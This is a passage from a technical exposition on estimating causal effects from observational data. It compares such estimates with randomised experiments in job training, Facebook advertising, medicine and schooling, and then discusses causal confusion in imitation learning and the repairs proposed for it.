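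The paper measures bias as the difference between two untrained groups, as Smith and Todd later did, and splits it into three parts:

B = E[Y(0) | controls] − E[Y(0) | non-participants] = B₁ + B₂ + B₃

B₁ comes from people whose propensity scores occur in only one of the two groups, which is a failure of overlap. B₂ comes from wrong weighting, because where the scores do overlap, non-participants can be concentrated at different scores from the controls, and a raw average doesn't correct for this. B₃ is the bias that remains between people with the same score. Since their recorded characteristics are alike, it reflects hidden selection.

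In lecture notes on the paper, Heckman, Smith and colleagues (2023) give the figures for 508 adult male controls and 388 non-participants. These are averages over 18 months, in dollars of earnings a month:

| Part of the bias | Dollars a month | Share of the raw difference |
|---|---|---|
| Poor overlap (B₁) | +218 | −64% |
| Wrong weighting (B₂) | −584 | 170% |
| Hidden selection (B₃) | +23 | −7% |
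| Raw difference (B) | −342 | 100% |

Some shares are negative because the parts have opposite signs. Most of the bias that had worried economists since LaLonde was of the first two kinds, which an analyst can see in the data and correct.

Hidden selection caused far less bias than the other sources of bias, but its bias was still large relative to the programme's small effect. Among the roughly 60% of controls with scores in the common range, it averaged $38 a month after careful correction for everything recorded. That is 87% of the $44 effect of training found in the experiment. The standard error of the bias is $63, so this average alone could be chance. However, the paper's formal tests reject the assumption behind matching, that people with the same score would have earned the same without training.

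Methods that handled overlap and weighting did similarly well. Matching each participant to a weighted average of non-participants with nearby scores had a bias of $47 a month. The two-step selection model that LaLonde had tested was off by −$521 when applied to everyone, which is worse than the raw difference. It was off by only −$36 when the sample was restricted to the common range and reweighted.

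The tests supported the assumption behind combining matching with difference-in-differences, which allows for hidden differences that stay constant over time. The combination was no more accurate for the men as a group, with a bias of $67, but it helped when the comparison group lived elsewhere. Heckman and colleagues compared controls in Jersey City and Providence with non-participants in Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne. Matching alone had a bias of −$216 a month, about five times the effect of the programme. Adding difference-in-differences reduced the bias to −$157, and also adjusting for other characteristics reduced it to −$69. But subtracting earlier earnings can't remove the effect of a local recession that starts later.

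Heckman, Ichimura and Todd (1997), in *Matching As An Econometric Evaluation Estimator*, also found that comparing participants with non-participants from the same labour markets who answered the same questionnaire eliminates much of the bias. The remaining bias is still a considerable fraction of the programme's effect. The surveys LaLonde used met neither condition.

In *Can Nonexperimental Comparison Group Methods Match the Findings from a Random Assignment*, Bloom, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2002) later compared control groups from welfare-to-work programmes in six states with one another, using up to three years of earlier earnings. Groups from the same state again did somewhat better than groups from other states, especially for earnings three to five years later. With a local group, a simple difference in averages or a regression did as well as more complex methods. The errors could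 be large at a single site but tended to cancel across many sites, much as the errors for individual trainees did in the CPS sample.

### What economists now agree on

Few economists would now defend an estimate from survey data without first explaining how people came to receive the treatment. *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program* separates participation in a training programme into eligibility, awareness, application, acceptance and enrolment. Each stage can select people for different reasons, so an analyst who records only the reasons for acceptance may miss a confounder that determined who applied.

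Researchers also widely agree that analysts should ensure overlap before estimating anything and run placebo tests afterwards. Imbens and Xu recommend both, and the JTPA results support ensuring overlap first.

Economists still disagree about which variables belong in the propensity score. Statisticians usually advise including everything available. Heckman and colleagues warn that a variable can predict enrolment very well and still worsen the bias if it is related to unrecorded causes of earnings. They see no general rule for choosing variables, and picking the best predictors of enrolment may not find the right ones.

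The larger disagreement is about what an analyst can conclude when every check passes. Imbens and Xu think modern methods can then give highly credible estimates. Bloom and colleagues asked whether the best methods work well enough to replace random assignment and answered "probably, 'No'", but they wanted the test repeated on other kinds of programme before drawing a firm conclusion.

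## The same test in advertising, medicine and education

Researchers have since repeated the job-training test in other fields, with much larger and more detailed datasets. The errors LaLonde found might have arisen because there were few trainees and the surveys recorded little about them. If so, a company that stores thousands of facts about each of its millions of users should be able to avoid such errors.

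### Facebook's advertising logs

Of the records in these tests, advertising logs are probably the most similar to what agents learn from. They contain many millions of examples of a situation (a user), an action (showing an ad) and an outcome (such as a purchase).

Facebook lets advertisers run an experiment alongside a campaign. It randomly splits the people an advertiser wants to reach into a test group and a control group. In the test group, the ad appears whenever it wins an auction for a slot on the user's screen. In the control group, Facebook holds the same auction but shows the runner-up if the advertiser's ad wins. Some people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't log in or because other advertisers win the auctions. The average effect on those who do see it (the ATT) is the difference in average purchases per person between the two groups, divided by the share of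 the test group that saw the ad.

An advertiser without an experiment has only the equivalent of the test group, within which it can compare users who saw the ad with users who didn't. This is a cleaner test than LaLonde's because both groups come from the same population and Facebook measures their purchases in the same way.

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2019) applied this test to 15 American advertising experiments. Matching and regression overestimated the effect of the ads. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used.

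Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the test on 663 experiments with a median of over 7 million users each. Many experiments tracked several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. For each user they had more than 5,000 variables, including age, number of friends, interests, recent activity, up to a month of earlier purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond to the ad. They used double machine learning and a version of Dehejia and Wahba's stratification, both with deep neural networks. The median estimates of lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the outcome among people who saw it, were:

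| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

(The figures in the version published in 2023 differ slightly.)

Double machine learning was the better of the two, but its estimates still differed from the experimental results by more than chance would explain in 75% of the comparisons. Adjusting for the variables brought the estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases. But advertisers couldn't correct the remaining error by scaling every estimate down, because some estimates were already too low. In one group of campaigns that raised purchases by about 4%, the median estimate was a 7% fall.

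### Why 5,000 variables were not enough

Facebook ranks the ads in an auction by the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants. People who are likely to buy anyway are therefore more likely to see the ad. People who spend a lot of time online are also more likely to see it, and they buy more online too.

Recording the prediction ought to solve much of this, but Facebook updates it throughout a campaign, and the researchers had only its value from the first auction in which the ad competed for each user. Most of the other variables dated from the Sunday before the campaign began. Suppose someone decides on the tenth day to buy a tent and starts browsing camping sites. The prediction rises, an ad for tents wins the next auction, and the person buys a tent. The values recorded earlier could be the same for this person as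 for someone who never thought about camping and never saw the ad.

Unconfoundedness failed because an automated system chose which ads to show, and the log didn't keep all the inputs behind its choices. Gordon and colleagues therefore call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Overlap was less of a problem. Whether a user sees an ad also depends on accidents, such as how far they scroll or whether the advertiser has used up the day's budget, so among similar users, some saw the ad and others didn't.

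Facebook could close much of the gap by storing the state of every auction, but that would mean keeping hundreds of values for each of probably billions of auctions a day. Gordon and colleagues doubt that a platform could justify the cost. But they mention a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that used a purpose-built bidding system and kept the data behind each bid. Its estimate of the ad's effect matched the result of an experiment.

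The estimates had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were also smaller when more of the test group had not seen the ad, because this left more people for comparison. They were still large even in these cases.

### A Windows feature that users could switch on themselves

In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices, while other users could already turn it on in their settings. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compares this experiment with a log of voluntary choices. Only 4.5% of devices in the log had the feature on. The variables covered hardware and patterns of use, and users who had opted in tended to use their computers more.

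Young and Dillon dropped the third of devices whose propensity scores were too extreme. For a general measure of performance, all five of their methods for adjusting the logged data then produced confidence intervals that included the experimental result. But when the prediction models were badly tuned, the doubly robust estimate was no better than the raw comparison. An analyst can detect bad tuning without an experiment by checking how well each model predicts cases it wasn't trained on.

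The feature was mainly meant to change a different, yes-or-no outcome, and estimates of that effect from the log were inaccurate. The best estimate was that the feature made the outcome 54% less likely, but the experiment found 43%, and adjustment barely improved on the raw comparison. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder, because Microsoft had recorded a standard set of variables that may not include what drives this outcome. Another possible reason is that users who opted in had done so before the two-week study, so they may have had longer to get used to the feature.

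A sensitivity analysis would have led an analyst to trust the wrong estimate. A hidden confounder would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and who had the feature to bring the biased estimate to zero, but only 1.3% to bring the correct one to zero. The analysis measures how far an estimate is from zero, and the effect on the targeted outcome was so large that even a seriously biased estimate was far from zero. This helps show whether the feature works, but not whether its benefit is large enough to justify using it. Among devices with the feature on, the recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome hardly better than guessing, which was a better warning of the bias.

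Estimates from the log did rank groups of devices correctly by how much the feature affected them, but the sizes of the effects were wrong. In the experiment, the average effect ranged from −23 percentage points in the least affected group to −46 in the most affected, while the log estimates ranged from −41 to −56. The error was nearly twice as large in the least affected group as in the most affected. A policy could use such a ranking to give out 1,000 places, but it would also need the effect sizes to decide where an action is worth taking at all.

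### Drug trials and insurance claims

Medical researchers increasingly analyse records by target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then select patients from the records to fit. This prevents some errors that are not caused by missing variables. For instance, suppose patients started treatment months after diagnosis, but an analyst counts them as treated from the day of diagnosis. The analyst then wrongly attributes to the treatment the months they had to survive to receive it. A Swedish registry study that emulated the IDEAL trial got results consistent with the trial's, while conventional analyses that introduced such errors reversed the association.

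The RCT-DUPLICATE programme used American insurance claims to emulate 32 randomised trials. The programme chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules could be found in claims data, according to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (2023). *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emulations' results and the trials'. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that researchers could copy closely using the claims. But the programme's researchers separated out those 16 trials after seeing the results, and a high correlation doesn't rule out errors that all go in the same direction.

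A later analysis of 29 of the trials found that three differences in design explained much of the disagreement. Some trials started treatment in hospital, which insurance claims don't show. Some had patients stop an existing treatment at the start, which rarely happens in ordinary care. In others, the drug took a long time to work, and patients outside trials often don't take a drug for that long. In such cases the emulation may correctly estimate a different effect from the one the trial measured.

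Wang and colleagues also reviewed 49 studies, covering many countries and types of records, that together compared 106 pairs of emulations and trials. The correlation between their results was only 0.58 overall, but it was 0.83 for the 62 pairs that met a predefined standard for close emulation. The average difference between emulation and trial results was close to zero, but only 59% of the emulations came within 20% of the trial's estimate, and only half reached the same conclusion about statistical significance.

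Emulations based on insurance claims gave risk ratios 11% lower than the trials. These ratios compare the risk of bad outcomes such as heart attacks, so a lower ratio makes a treatment look better, although the review describes the difference as underestimating the effect.

### Students who chose their own lesson

LaLonde's trainees and survey respondents differed in more than how they ended up with or without training. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, removed these other differences by randomising twice. They first assigned 445 psychology students at random to one of two groups. They then randomly assigned each student in the first group to a 15-minute lesson in mathematics or vocabulary, and let students in the second group choose between the two. Both groups had the same lessons and took the same test.

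Among students assigned to lessons at random, the mathematics lesson raised mathematics scores by 4.01 points out of 18. Among students who chose their lesson, the raw difference was 5.01 points, an error of 1.00. For vocabulary, the figures were 8.25 and 9.00 points out of 30, an error of 0.75. Linear regression on the recorded variables removed 84% of the mathematics error and 94% of the vocabulary error, and most of the propensity-score methods removed between 59% and 96%.

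The researchers had planned for this by asking the students beforehand about what might influence their choice, such as how much they liked mathematics and whether they preferred literature. They then repeated the adjustment using only sex, age, marital status and race, which many data sets contain. Stratifying on those four variables removed 17% of the error in mathematics and 30% in vocabulary. The four were well balanced after the adjustment, so an analyst who had only them would have seen nothing wrong, but 9 of the full set of 25 variables were still outside the recommended range.

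The percentages are less precise than they look, because the errors before adjustment were only 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors in size and could both be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that adjustment did no harm than that it removed 94% of a bias.

### School programmes and development projects

Weidmann and Miratrix (2019), in *Lurking inferential monsters?*, studied 14 programmes in English primary schools, from online tutoring to chess lessons and free breakfasts, that had already been through randomised trials. Like Smith and Todd, they measured bias by comparing two untreated groups. They used a national database of pupils to match every control school with a similar school that had not taken part in the trials, then compared test results at age 11.

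Before matching, the schools in the trials scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on average, which would have made the programmes look harmful. After matching and adjustment, the average difference was close to zero. Allowing for sampling noise, the typical size of the bias across 42 estimates was 0.03 standard deviations, and none was above 0.11. The database had earlier test results for pupils and schools, and there were usually more than 1,000 suitable schools to choose from. But most of the programmes lasted less than a year and took little teaching time, and schools may have stronger hidden reasons for adopting more radical programmes.

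Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, came to a gloomier conclusion from 44 trials in developing countries. As with Facebook's ads, some people who were offered a programme didn't take it up, so the researchers could compare those who did with those who didn't. The average bias was again small, at −0.047 standard deviations, but it varied widely from one trial to another. They propose adding this variation to the usual margin of error:

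estimate − μ ± 1.96 × √(σ² + s² + τ²)

Here μ is the average bias in past comparisons, s is its standard error, τ is the standard deviation of the bias across trials, and σ is the ordinary standard error of the new estimate. A bigger sample shrinks only σ. With their values of 0.035 for s and 0.161 for τ, even an infinitely large study would have a standard error of 0.165. If such a study estimated a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, which would be large for many programmes, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.62. A randomised trial with full take-up would need 148 people to match that precision.

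In these trials, ordinary 95% intervals included the experimental result only 70% of the time, while the wider intervals included it 94% of the time. The formula relies on a new study coming from the same pool as the old ones, so it would be of little use for advertising logs, where the bias is mostly upward and on a different scale.

### What the successful comparisons had in common

The size of the record did not predict success. Facebook's logs covered 7.9 billion cases but gave poor estimates, while data from 210 students who chose their own lesson gave a fairly good one. Success was more closely associated with whether the record included people's reasons at the time they chose. The students had said how they felt about mathematics minutes before choosing a lesson, whereas Facebook's record of its users could be weeks out of date.

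Measuring the outcome before treatment also seems to help. Weidmann and Miratrix describe a study of smaller classes in Tennessee that had no earlier test scores, and its average bias was 0.17 standard deviations. But earlier outcomes don't guarantee an accurate estimate, since Facebook had a month of them for many campaigns. The comparison also needs similar cases that weren't treated. Another study looked at a programme for the worst-performing schools in an area, which left no similar schools to compare them with. In medicine, results from records agreed more closely with trial results when the records covered the same treatment and outcome as the trial.

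These patterns are suggestive at best, because the fields differ in many other ways. The Wang review tested such features directly within medicine, and its final model explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

How much bias an analyst can tolerate also depends on the size of the effect. The typical effect of a Facebook campaign on everyone eligible to see it was between 0.004 and 0.028 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. The typical bias of 0.03 in the school study looks negligible beside the effects its trials were designed to detect, but it is larger than the typical Facebook effect. None of these comparisons tested a trained agent, but by analogy, a support log might be good enough to show that escalation helps with hard tickets and still be useless for choosing between two policies whose solution rates differ by one percentage point.

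### Which comparisons get published

In most of these studies, the researchers knew the experimental result before they analysed the records. They could have adjusted their analysis until it matched the experiment, perhaps without meaning to, and failed comparisons might never have been published. All the medical emulations in the 2026 review came after the trials they copied, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. The review also mentions an older analysis of 16 cases in which the study of routine health records was published before the trial. Those studies markedly overestimated treatment effects, and their mortality ratios differed from the trials' by a factor of 1.31 on average. However, they were not designed as emulations, so the later studies' greater accuracy may not be due to knowing the trial results.

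Some researchers took precautions against choosing methods or experiments that favoured a particular result. Bernard and colleagues used automated methods that left them few choices. Weidmann and Miratrix chose their method before running it on the full set of programmes, although they had already tried several on the chess lessons. Gordon and colleagues analysed a random selection of Facebook's large experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that suited them. Two of these three studies are among the more pessimistic, but they also cover different fields from the medical emulations, which could explain the difference.

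Every within-study comparison also needs an experiment, which excludes questions that nobody could randomise. RCT-DUPLICATE further selected only trials that looked feasible to emulate. Its correlation of 0.82 therefore applies to drugs already tested in trials, whose effects could plausibly be seen in insurance claims.

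## Experiments in which imitators learn the wrong cause

Researchers have also tested imitating agents directly, mostly in simulators, where they can add a misleading cue or hide information and measure how well a clone performs. A clone that sees everything the recorded person saw can still fail because it relies on a by-product of the person's action. A clone can also fail because the person knew something that the log leaves out, and that problem needs different fixes.

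### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

Many cars have a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, one with the dashboard in view and one with it masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

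Such a rule can look good on recorded driving. Suppose a log covers 1,000 moments, during which the driver brakes five times for 20 moments each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a moment ago. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the ten moments when the driver starts or stops braking, so it is 99% accurate. But a car that follows the rule and starts with the light off will never brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. Testing the rule on more recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, since in those the driver's braking turns the light on.

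de Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two clones with identical networks on the same demonstrations, but let one of them also see the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

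The clones' scores approached the expert's as the demonstrations increased if the clones were trained without the number or its equivalent. Clones trained with it needed far more demonstrations to reach the same scores, or never reached them. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when it played.

The paper also reprints results from an earlier study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where nobody had planted a cue. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far. It also had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4, though these counts varied a lot) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). De Haan and his co-authors consider this strong evidence that the problem occurs in realistic settings. The results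 match what they would expect, but the earlier study didn't test whether the policy drove worse because it copied past actions.

Correlations in the log don't show which inputs determined the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the expert chose its next action using two variables, which shared 0.71 and 0.38 bits of information with that action. The expert's previous action shared 0.65 bits with it, more than the second variable did, even though the expert didn't use it to choose.

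de Haan and colleagues therefore repaired the clones by intervention. They trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, which amounts to one policy for each theory about what the expert responds to. They then let it attempt the task with different subsets and used the total reward from each attempt to estimate which inputs helped. Thirty inputs already allow more than a billion subsets, so they assumed that each input's contribution could be estimated separately. On MountainCar and Hopper, this removed most of the damage within tens of attempts. On the Atari games, where another network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, it clearly improved all three clones and fully repaired those for Pong and UpNDown.

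In a variant, the expert said what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagreed most. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. Both versions need more than a log, because someone has to run unfinished policies and then score the attempts or say what to do.

### Later work on misleading cues

Spencer and co-authors objected in 2021 that these examples contain no real confounder, because the clone sees everything that influenced the expert (cited in Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022, *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*). They argued that the clone fails because its own actions lead to situations that the demonstrations rarely cover, such as driving towards a pedestrian with the brake light still off. The 2019 results partly support this view, since more demonstrations closed the gap in some tasks. The distinction matters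 to developers because masking the dashboard or recording more varied driving can fix this failure, but neither can supply information that the log never contained.

Other researchers looked for solutions that need less outside help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses clones that repeat the expert's previous action. Because this misleading cue is known in advance, the method can be simpler and never lets the clone act during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find cues to mask by varying a system's starting state, without needing a reward or an expert to question. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a real cause, and they demonstrate it on two small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simulated arm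 to a target.

The problem still affects current robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves a large robot model unchanged and trains a small network to correct it, using moments when a human operator takes over. The network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model would have taken. If the model would have moved 5 mm left and the operator moved 2 mm right, the correction is 7 mm right.

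If the small network receives the large model's intended action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly (5 mm right) and must then predict the operator's whole action (2 mm right). Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which is far too much to learn from a few takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a flexible pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction network raised this to 95% when the network didn't receive the intended action and lowered it to 40% when it did. The samples were small, so the drop from 57.5% to 40% could be chance, but the gap between 95% and 40% is hard to explain that way.

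These were corrections by people, the kind of record Meta wanted from its staff. Guo and co-authors describe the wider problem as a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form.

### A model that takes its own actions as evidence

Masking inputs doesn't help when the problem is something the person knew and the log omits. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down on icy days, even where they can't see the ice. A car trained on logs of their driving, without the forecast, might happen to drive fast and then infer from its own speed that there is no ice.

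In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) traced this error to confusing actions an agent observes with actions it takes itself. The support tickets illustrate their argument. Half of all tickets were hard, but 80% of those that staff escalated were. Even if the log omits difficulty, an escalation by staff is therefore a clue that the ticket was hard.

Now a model trained on this log receives a new ticket. It can't detect whether the ticket is hard, so it escalates at random. Because the choice is random, the probability that the ticket is hard is still 0.5. But the model has learned to continue records in which staff chose which tickets to escalate, so it predicts as if the probability were 0.8. It predicts a success rate of 59%, the rate for tickets that staff escalated, when the correct figure is 72.5%.

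For a ticket it keeps, the model predicts 78% instead of 60%. If the company used these forecasts to choose actions, it would never escalate anything, which is the same mistake the learner in the original example made by comparing raw solution rates. Predicting the log accurately is enough to cause this, even if the model contains no explicit estimate of difficulty.

The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden information, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. After an action by staff, the right way to update is

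P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". After an action by the model, it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The missing factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that someone who knows θ would choose a. The model chose without knowing θ, so its action was equally likely whatever θ was, and the factor cancels out. The model can then learn about θ from the effects of its actions, but not from having taken them.

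### How the error compounds

The false evidence accumulates if a task requires several decisions. Suppose staff decide before each reply to a customer whether to consult a senior engineer, and do so 80% of the time on hard tickets and 20% on easy ones, regardless of what they did before. Each time the model consults an engineer, the odds it assigns to the ticket being hard are multiplied by four:

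| Consultations so far, all by the model | Probability of "hard", own actions as evidence | Chance that it consults again | Probability of "hard", own actions as interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 50% |

The model soon behaves as if it were almost certain, although it has learned nothing about the ticket. Its action sequences look just like the staff's, but it assigns them to tickets at random.

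The model's own actions can outweigh the feedback that should correct this. In an example by Ortega and colleagues, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best arm pulls one at random and wins nothing. That arm is now a third as likely as any other to be the best, so its probability should fall from 20% to 8%. But experts pull the best arm six times as often as any other, so a model that mistakes its own pull for an expert's also multiplies the arm's odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds, and the arm's probability rises to 33% despite the loss.

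Ortega and co-authors show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run, but in another it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five of the 20 pulls. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms at first, then chose the best one in 14 of the 15 pulls that made up the last five of each run. These runs are only illustrations, but a larger experiment gave similar results.

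In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) let imitators play for 2,000 steps under many combinations of expert skill and feedback quality. Under some combinations, cloning eventually matched the expert. Under others, the clone kept pulling whichever arm it tried first and was right a fifth of the time, no better than chance. A slight change in expert skill or feedback quality could change the result. The slot-machine arithmetic may explain this, because the long-run result there depends only on whether the false evidence from the clone's actions is stronger on average than the true evidence from the feedback.

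Cloning worked over a wider range of conditions when the experts were less reliable, because a consistent expert's actions seem to reveal more. This adds to the difficulty of imitating skilled staff from their logs, which also contain few examples of other actions.

Ortega and colleagues expect this problem to be negligible where observations quickly reveal what the expert knew, but say it is serious where observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more information. They illustrate the serious case with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice.

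### Asking the expert

The formula for interventions is easy to use if P(a | θ) is known, but the predictions of a network trained on a log already include this factor, and the log doesn't record θ. The developer can't have the network practise on the log either. If the network escalates a ticket that staff kept, the log doesn't show what would have happened next, and another record that begins with an escalation may come from a ticket of different difficulty. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even if the log contained every possible sequence of events.

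A repair therefore has to add an expert to question, access to the environment, or assumptions about the hidden variable. Researchers have tested the repairs described here in simulators, with hidden variables they designed themselves and programs rather than people as the experts. The results show whether a repair works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real logs satisfy those assumptions.

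The most direct fix is to let the agent act during training and ask an expert at each step what they would have done, which Ortega and co-authors call counterfactual teaching. At the support company, an agent would work through practice tickets while a staff member who knew each ticket's difficulty marked the right action at each step. The agent would learn to predict these marks from everything that had happened so far, including its own earlier actions. Since it chose those actions without knowing the difficulty, they wouldn't help it predict the marks, and it would learn not to treat them as clues to the difficulty.

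The procedure resembles DAgger, an algorithm from 2011 that developers already used to stop small mistakes from compounding. A perfect clone would hardly need DAgger for that purpose. But Ortega and co-authors argue that when the expert knows something the agent doesn't, no amount of data removes the clone's bias, so the agent needs the expert's answers. Vuorio and colleagues tested DAgger on three simulated control tasks, and the agent it trained soon performed almost as well as an imitator that had been told the hidden variable.

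The expert must know the hidden information, be available throughout training, and be able to judge situations they would never have got into. As de Haan and co-authors note, nobody can put a human driver into the dangerous positions a half-trained car might reach.

Swamy and colleagues prove that practice can also work without questions if the agent compares its entire behaviour with the expert's demonstrations. The agent must be able to work out the hidden information eventually and recover from its early mistakes. This kind of training can be difficult. Vuorio and co-authors tried a well-known version called GAIL, in which a second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. GAIL did better than plain cloning on one of their three tasks and worse on the other two.

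### Inferring what the expert knew

Vuorio and colleagues developed a method that needs no expert during training, only access to the environment:

1. The agent explores, and a network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds.
2. The network estimates the hidden variable for each recorded demonstration.
3. The agent learns to copy the expert's actions, given those estimates.
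4. At work, it keeps updating its estimate and acts as the expert would if the estimate were right.

The first step avoids the false evidence because the exploring agent's actions can't depend on something it doesn't know. The colour-blind learner could trust its own button presses for the same reason.

On the slot-machine problem, the method closely matched the ideal policy that treats its past actions as interventions. On the three control tasks, the hidden variable was which of a lunar lander's controls fired the left engine and which the right, how fast a simulated animal should run, or where it should run to. A clone with a memory did much worse than an imitator that knew the variable. The new method clearly beat the clone on all three tasks, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. Vuorio and co-authors made the environments somewhat random so that imitators would be more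 likely to rely on the expert's actions than on the environment's responses. They also generated unlimited demonstrations.

The hidden variable must stay the same throughout a task. A ticket's difficulty meets this condition because it was fixed before staff opened the ticket, but a road can be icy on some stretches of a long drive and not on others. The company would also have to let an agent explore on real or simulated tickets.

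Vuorio and co-authors prove that a log alone can be enough in principle, but every recorded task would have to go on forever and include every action in every situation infinitely often. Each record would then show how its own environment worked. An ordinary ticket is closed after a few steps, so it doesn't meet this condition.

### Using past states as instruments

Economists also deal with hidden confounders by using an instrument, which is something that changes how often people take an action, has nothing to do with the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of fuel prices. Air fares and ticket sales both rise during holidays, so a program could conclude from the records that higher fares increase sales. Higher fuel prices also raise fares but don't affect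 how many people want to fly, so the change in sales when fuel prices rise shows how fares affect sales.

The weekday could be an instrument in the support log. Suppose staff escalate 10 percentage points more tickets on Fridays, for hard and easy tickets alike, and Friday's tickets are otherwise the same as any other day's. If the solution rate is 1.25 points higher on Fridays, the average effect of escalation is 1.25 / 0.10 = 12.5 points, which is correct even though the calculation doesn't use difficulty.

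Swamy and colleagues use instruments in imitation learning to remove disturbances the expert never intended. In their example, a pilot tries to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone left and is still turning it left a moment later, so in the log the pilot appears to steer left when the drone is on the left. A clone that copies this will swerve more than the pilot did, because it will steer left while the wind also pushes it left.

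Here the wind confounds the relation between state and action, not the relation between action and outcome. If sₜ is the drone's state at time t, π the pilot's intended policy and uₜ the new disturbance at that time, the recorded action is

aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁.

The disturbance uₜ₋₁ also influenced the previous action and, through it, the current state sₜ. The state before that, sₜ₋₁, can serve as an instrument because it affects the current state but came too early for uₜ₋₁ to influence it. The learner looks for a policy that satisfies

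E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0,

meaning that its errors average zero among all cases with the same earlier state. One of the paper's two methods uses a simulator to replay each step with fresh wind, then pairs the new state with the action from the log. The other needs only the log. A second network tries to predict the policy's errors from the earlier state, and the policy changes until no predictable errors remain.

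In simulations of a lunar lander and two running robots, both methods recovered the expert's intended policy better than cloning did. On the robots, they nearly matched the expert's performance once they had enough data. If a clone and an instrument-based policy still differ greatly after training on plenty of data, the log probably contains disturbances of this kind.

Economists often have to argue at length that an instrument is valid, but Swamy writes that here "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free". Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, later tested a case where this instrument fails. They let each disturbance affect three consecutive actions instead of two, so the state one step back was no longer a valid instrument, and both methods performed considerably worse.

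A learner can use a state from further back in time. The state has to be old enough to be a valid instrument, but older states are less predictive of the current one. Zeng and colleagues test whether a given past state is valid by fitting a policy as if it were, then checking whether the remaining errors are independent of that state. With enough demonstrations, the test found a valid state more than 80% of the time under every type of disturbance they tried, and around 90% of the time on the two running robots. But it can't distinguish valid from invalid instruments if all relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed. It may also do worse if the nature of the disturbances changes over time.

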